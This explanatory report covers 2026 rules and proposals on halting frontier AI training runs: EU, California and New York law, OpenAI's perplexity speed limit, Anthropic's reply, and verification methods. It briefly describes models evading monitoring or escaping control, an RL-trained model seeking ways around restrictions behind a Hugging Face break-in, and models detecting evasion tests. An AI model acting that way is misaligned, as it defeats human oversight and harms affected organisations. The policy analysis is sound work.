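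As of December 2026, Article 9 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU agreed that year, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices.

### Europe's duties for the largest general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations does. That threshold is about 17 times the roughly 5.9 × 10^23 operations used to train Chinchilla, the 2022 model discussed earlier. Providers of models above this risk level must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. They must also reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development, report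 serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

The Act sets no pass marks or test dates for these duties. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

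Signatories write a safety framework that defines measurable tiers of risk and explains which risks they would accept. The framework also schedules quick tests throughout a model's life, which can be triggered by dates, stages of development or amounts of training compute. This closely matches the schedule of quick and full tests recommended earlier. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notice. The framework should therefore exist within about six weeks of the company learning how large the run will be, which for a planned run could be before training starts.

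The Code also has the clearest stopping rule in this body of law. Signatories commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must reduce them before continuing. But each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, using risk tiers it defined.

The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, require measures against a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Such measures might conceivably include pausing further training of a model already on sale, but they would be hard to apply to a new run whose model nobody outside the company has used.

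### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a higher compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify these risk thresholds or when in a run to test a model against them.

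SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company voluntarily promised in its framework to pause training at a given score, that promise would therefore become enforceable. But the law gives companies no incentive to make such a promise, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

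Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The office can't order a company to stop training.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before they started training a covered model. The bill came closer than any current US law to requiring developers to set the conditions for halting a run before training begins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

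New York's RAISE Act also lost its strongest provision, a ban on large developers releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed the act with the ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

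| Law | Must criteria exist before or during training? | Who checks? | Can an authority stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Before the test, not necessarily before training | The company, or a notified body for some products; national authorities | No, but they can order a system withdrawn |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | The Code of Practice calls for risk tiers and tests during development | The Commission's AI Office | No express power; it can restrict or recall a model |
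| California SB 53 | A published framework with thresholds, at no set point in a run | Attorney general; the emergency office receives reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | No |

### What OpenAI promised for the law and what it promised voluntarily

OpenAI has two documents, and its stronger promise about stopping development is in the one it didn't write for regulators. The one for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, is both the framework that California requires OpenAI to publish and the public summary of the framework required by the EU Code. OpenAI applies the framework's procedures to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, the company won't deploy the model without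 further safeguards.

The framework has no equivalent rule for halting a run. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies that one with unacceptable risk would not be, but OpenAI doesn't say what would happen to a run in progress. The framework sets performance levels in advance for tests before deployment, although whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on a "holistic judgment". Quick tests between full assessments can be triggered by, for example, the release of an updated model or a reason to think that a model's risk has changed, but neither example is tied to a point in a training run. This document is only the public summary for the EU, and the full framework may be more specific.

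The highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. A rule that takes effect at deployment would come too late for such a model, which could already have tools and network access during training.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still being developed. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs described the requirement more broadly in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the framework requires the company to "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard" (Lehane, 2026). However, a company can later interpret its own policy less strictly.

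| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet legal duties in California and the EU | To manage severe risks, sometimes beyond what the law requires |
| If the risk is too high | No deployment without more safeguards | No release at High, and safeguards during development at Critical |
| Rule on stopping a run | None stated | OpenAI says it must slow or stop what it can't safeguard |
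| If OpenAI breaks it | California can seek penalties | Mostly damage to its reputation |

The last row is slightly oversimplified, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to follow the voluntary framework while ignoring it, the attorney general might have grounds to sue. Copying the promise to stop development into the legal framework would remove the doubt about whether the state could enforce it. When OpenAI published the legal framework in May, it said the document applied only the relevant parts of the voluntary one.

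### Bills before Congress

No US federal law requires any of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared three proposals from members of Congress as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status in early December 2026 |
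|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

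The SAFE AI Act would affect training most directly. An evaluator working inside a company could see when a halt trigger is met, and a limit on growth could determine how long a run may last. But most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it is signed, so if it were signed in January 2027, it would change little before mid-2028. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not prevent a model from escaping during testing.

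The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors would then have to introduce their bills again.

The companies have asked for some of the same powers. Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on capability, and for governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development, as happened to Hugging Face. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles Amodei proposed for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The proposals for embedded evaluators and a speed limit closely resemble provisions in the SAFE AI draft.

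The White House has relied on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) critically summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

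### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure the speed of AI development, which a speed limit would need. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built a broader plan around it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan's two principles. First, limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Second, a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

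Suppose the companies agree on a first limit, which a run may pass only if the company's monitors catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts. One company's run approaches the limit in week 12 of 16, and its monitors catch 94%. The company halts the run at the limit and improves its monitoring, and it may resume the run when the monitors catch 99%. Every company would use the same limit to trigger a halt and the same condition to allow a restart.

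OpenAI proposes that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the plan doesn't say where that limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

For the measurement, OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

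perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of e^1.9, or 6.7, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 6.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.8, the perplexity is 6.0. Each 0.1 drop in loss cuts perplexity by about 9.5%, whatever the starting point, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. OpenAI reports the loss and calls it log-perplexity.

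Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, progress in prediction is the thing to measure. Perplexity also has practical advantages over counting compute, the measure used in the EU and California laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who pointed out that much recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently. Such progress lowers perplexity but doesn't change the compute count. A company could also plan a run to end just short of a perplexity limit, because the run owner can measure loss at every checkpoint and forecast it from the scaling formula.

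### Why scores from two companies don't compare

A tokeniser is the software that splits text into tokens, and each developer has its own. Take a passage of 1,000 characters on which two models have the same total loss, 475. They predict the passage equally well, but one tokeniser splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
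| Model A | 250 | 1.90 | 6.7 | 0.475 |
| Model B | 200 | 2.38 | 10.8 | 0.475 |

B looks much worse by perplexity. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Taylor and McCoy developed another way to adjust for tokenisers in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* and found that the effect is large enough to distort comparisons between models. A change of tokeniser can also distort one company's record over time. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokeniser the company introduced with GPT-4o.

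The choice of test text is harder to correct for. According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. The scaling formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94 on ordinary text. That doesn't make GPT-3.5 twice as good, because code often repeats names and fixed phrases, which makes the next token easier to guess.

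The mix of texts in a test can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model X has a loss of 1.6 on code and 2.2 on prose, while model Y has 1.8 on code and 1.9 on prose. X has the lower average loss on a test that is 80% code (1.72 to 1.82), but Y has the lower average on one that is 80% prose (1.88 to 2.08). *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) made this visible by measuring how well models predict each of 546 kinds of English text and code, instead of reporting one average.

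A shared limit therefore needs a shared text, scored per character, that no company has trained on. OpenAI's source code can't be used, because OpenAI won't give it to its rivals, and they would have reason to object to a test drawn from one competitor's work. The text must also be long. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are independent, 10,000 tokens give a standard error of 0.02 and a million give 0.002. The difference matters because GPT-4 scores about 0.91 on OpenAI's scale, only 0.08 below GPT-3.5, according to overfeed.news' short summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted it.

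Even on a perfect test text, lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model can have lower perplexity than a more accurate one.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its data and offered to work on common measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

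One problem with a limit based on pretraining loss is that it leaves out everything a model gains from RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

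OpenAI's data support this objection. As Mowshowitz reads them, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress up to late 2025. Such a limit would be more useful now, because pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

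Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train in ways that raise the loss without making the model worse. Yano and colleagues found that models pretrained without learning-rate decay had a higher loss but did better after fine-tuning. A company could therefore get the same effect without trying to game the measure, by choosing that schedule.

A company could cheat even more simply by using software to flatten a model's predictions. If the correct token gets a probability of 60% instead of 80%, the loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.51, but the model's first choice stays the same. An inspector with the weights could detect and reverse this, but would find it harder to object to a changed training schedule, which may have a good technical reason.

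The objection that should worry safety staff most is that a limit covering only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. At OpenAI, RL had reinforced the search for ways around restrictions in the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A limit on loss alone could therefore make models more dangerous at any given level of ability.

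Anthropic instead proposes tracking three measures in addition to loss: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This partly answers Mowshowitz, who had complained days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete measure. But each added measure has a problem that perplexity was meant to avoid: tests of overall ability saturate, a model may recognise that it is being tested for evasion, and METR and Anthropic have already struggled to agree on whether AI research has accelerated past a threshold.

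The two proposals are more compatible than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and a company could agree to stop when any one of several measures reaches its limit. The company would then gain little by gaming the loss, because the finished model would still have to pass the ability test. Using several measures would cause more false stops, but these matter less if the conditions for continuing are clear.

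### Why companies want shared limits

Both companies argue that a careful developer would lose too much ground to rivals by slowing down alone. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found the same view among executives and researchers, who were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

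Whether an agreement would hold depends on what companies would do if they could get ahead. Suppose each of two companies values the outcomes as follows, in invented points:

| Outcome for a company | Prefers mutual restraint | Prefers to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races while its rival slows | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

A company that prefers mutual restraint will slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, slowing is worth 4 × 2/3, or 2.67 points, and racing is worth the same (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3). Such companies mainly need evidence about each other. A company that prefers to lead does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it needs both that evidence and a penalty for breaking the agreement, worth more than 2 points in this example.

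Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. If every company shares that preference, better information might be enough. But outsiders can't tell from an essay what a company prefers, and OpenAI's plan lacks the checks and penalties that a law could provide.

The form of the limit also affects who gains. A fixed ceiling lets rivals catch up because the leader reaches it first, while a speed limit that allows everyone the same rate of improvement preserves the leader's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing down, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the limits alone, though it doesn't refute Amodei's argument about risk.

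### Earlier plans for pausing together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. No leading laboratory stopped. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but did not specify what a company would have to show before resuming.

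Alaga and Schuett, whose higher bar for resuming came up earlier, tied a pause to test results later that year in *Coordinated Pausing*. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside bodies test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. Everyone studies the ability and prepares safeguards.
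5. Work resumes once developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

They described four ways to support such a scheme: public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor for all of them, and a legal duty. They also warned that competitors who agree to restrict their work may violate antitrust law. OpenAI's version may reduce that risk because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually.

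In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody checked them. A company can also move far from its earlier position, as Anthropic did when it later stopped promising a pause.

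OpenAI has moved the other way. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself. A later post by Altman and Pachocki, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, called for coordinated action that would include "slowing frontier development when needed". The Decoder thought this fit awkwardly with the same post's goal of building an automated AI researcher.

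### How anyone could check

To verify a shared limit, an inspector has to establish that the reported score is true and that no other run exists. Checking the score mostly requires access to the company's checkpoints. An outside body could keep the test text secret, run it on a checkpoint inside the company's secure systems, and record the checkpoint's hash. It would need to choose the checkpoint itself, because the company could otherwise submit a weaker one.

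Unreported runs are harder to find. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Developers would keep a record of each run, which inspectors could check by repeating part of the run, and governments would track who owns the chips. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a secret run used 10% of a company's chips, a random check of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of them.

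The calculation fails if the chips are in a building that inspectors don't know about, or in a country that hasn't joined. It also works less well for RL, where much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which can look like ordinary use of a finished model. Anthropic's condition for a credible slowdown, that laboratories in several countries check on one another, is therefore hard to meet.

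Companies could start with a smaller step that needs no treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, and an outside body could score their existing models on the same secret text. No training run would depend on the result, so a dispute over it would do little harm. The companies would also learn whether they can agree on a measurement before they have to negotiate a limit.
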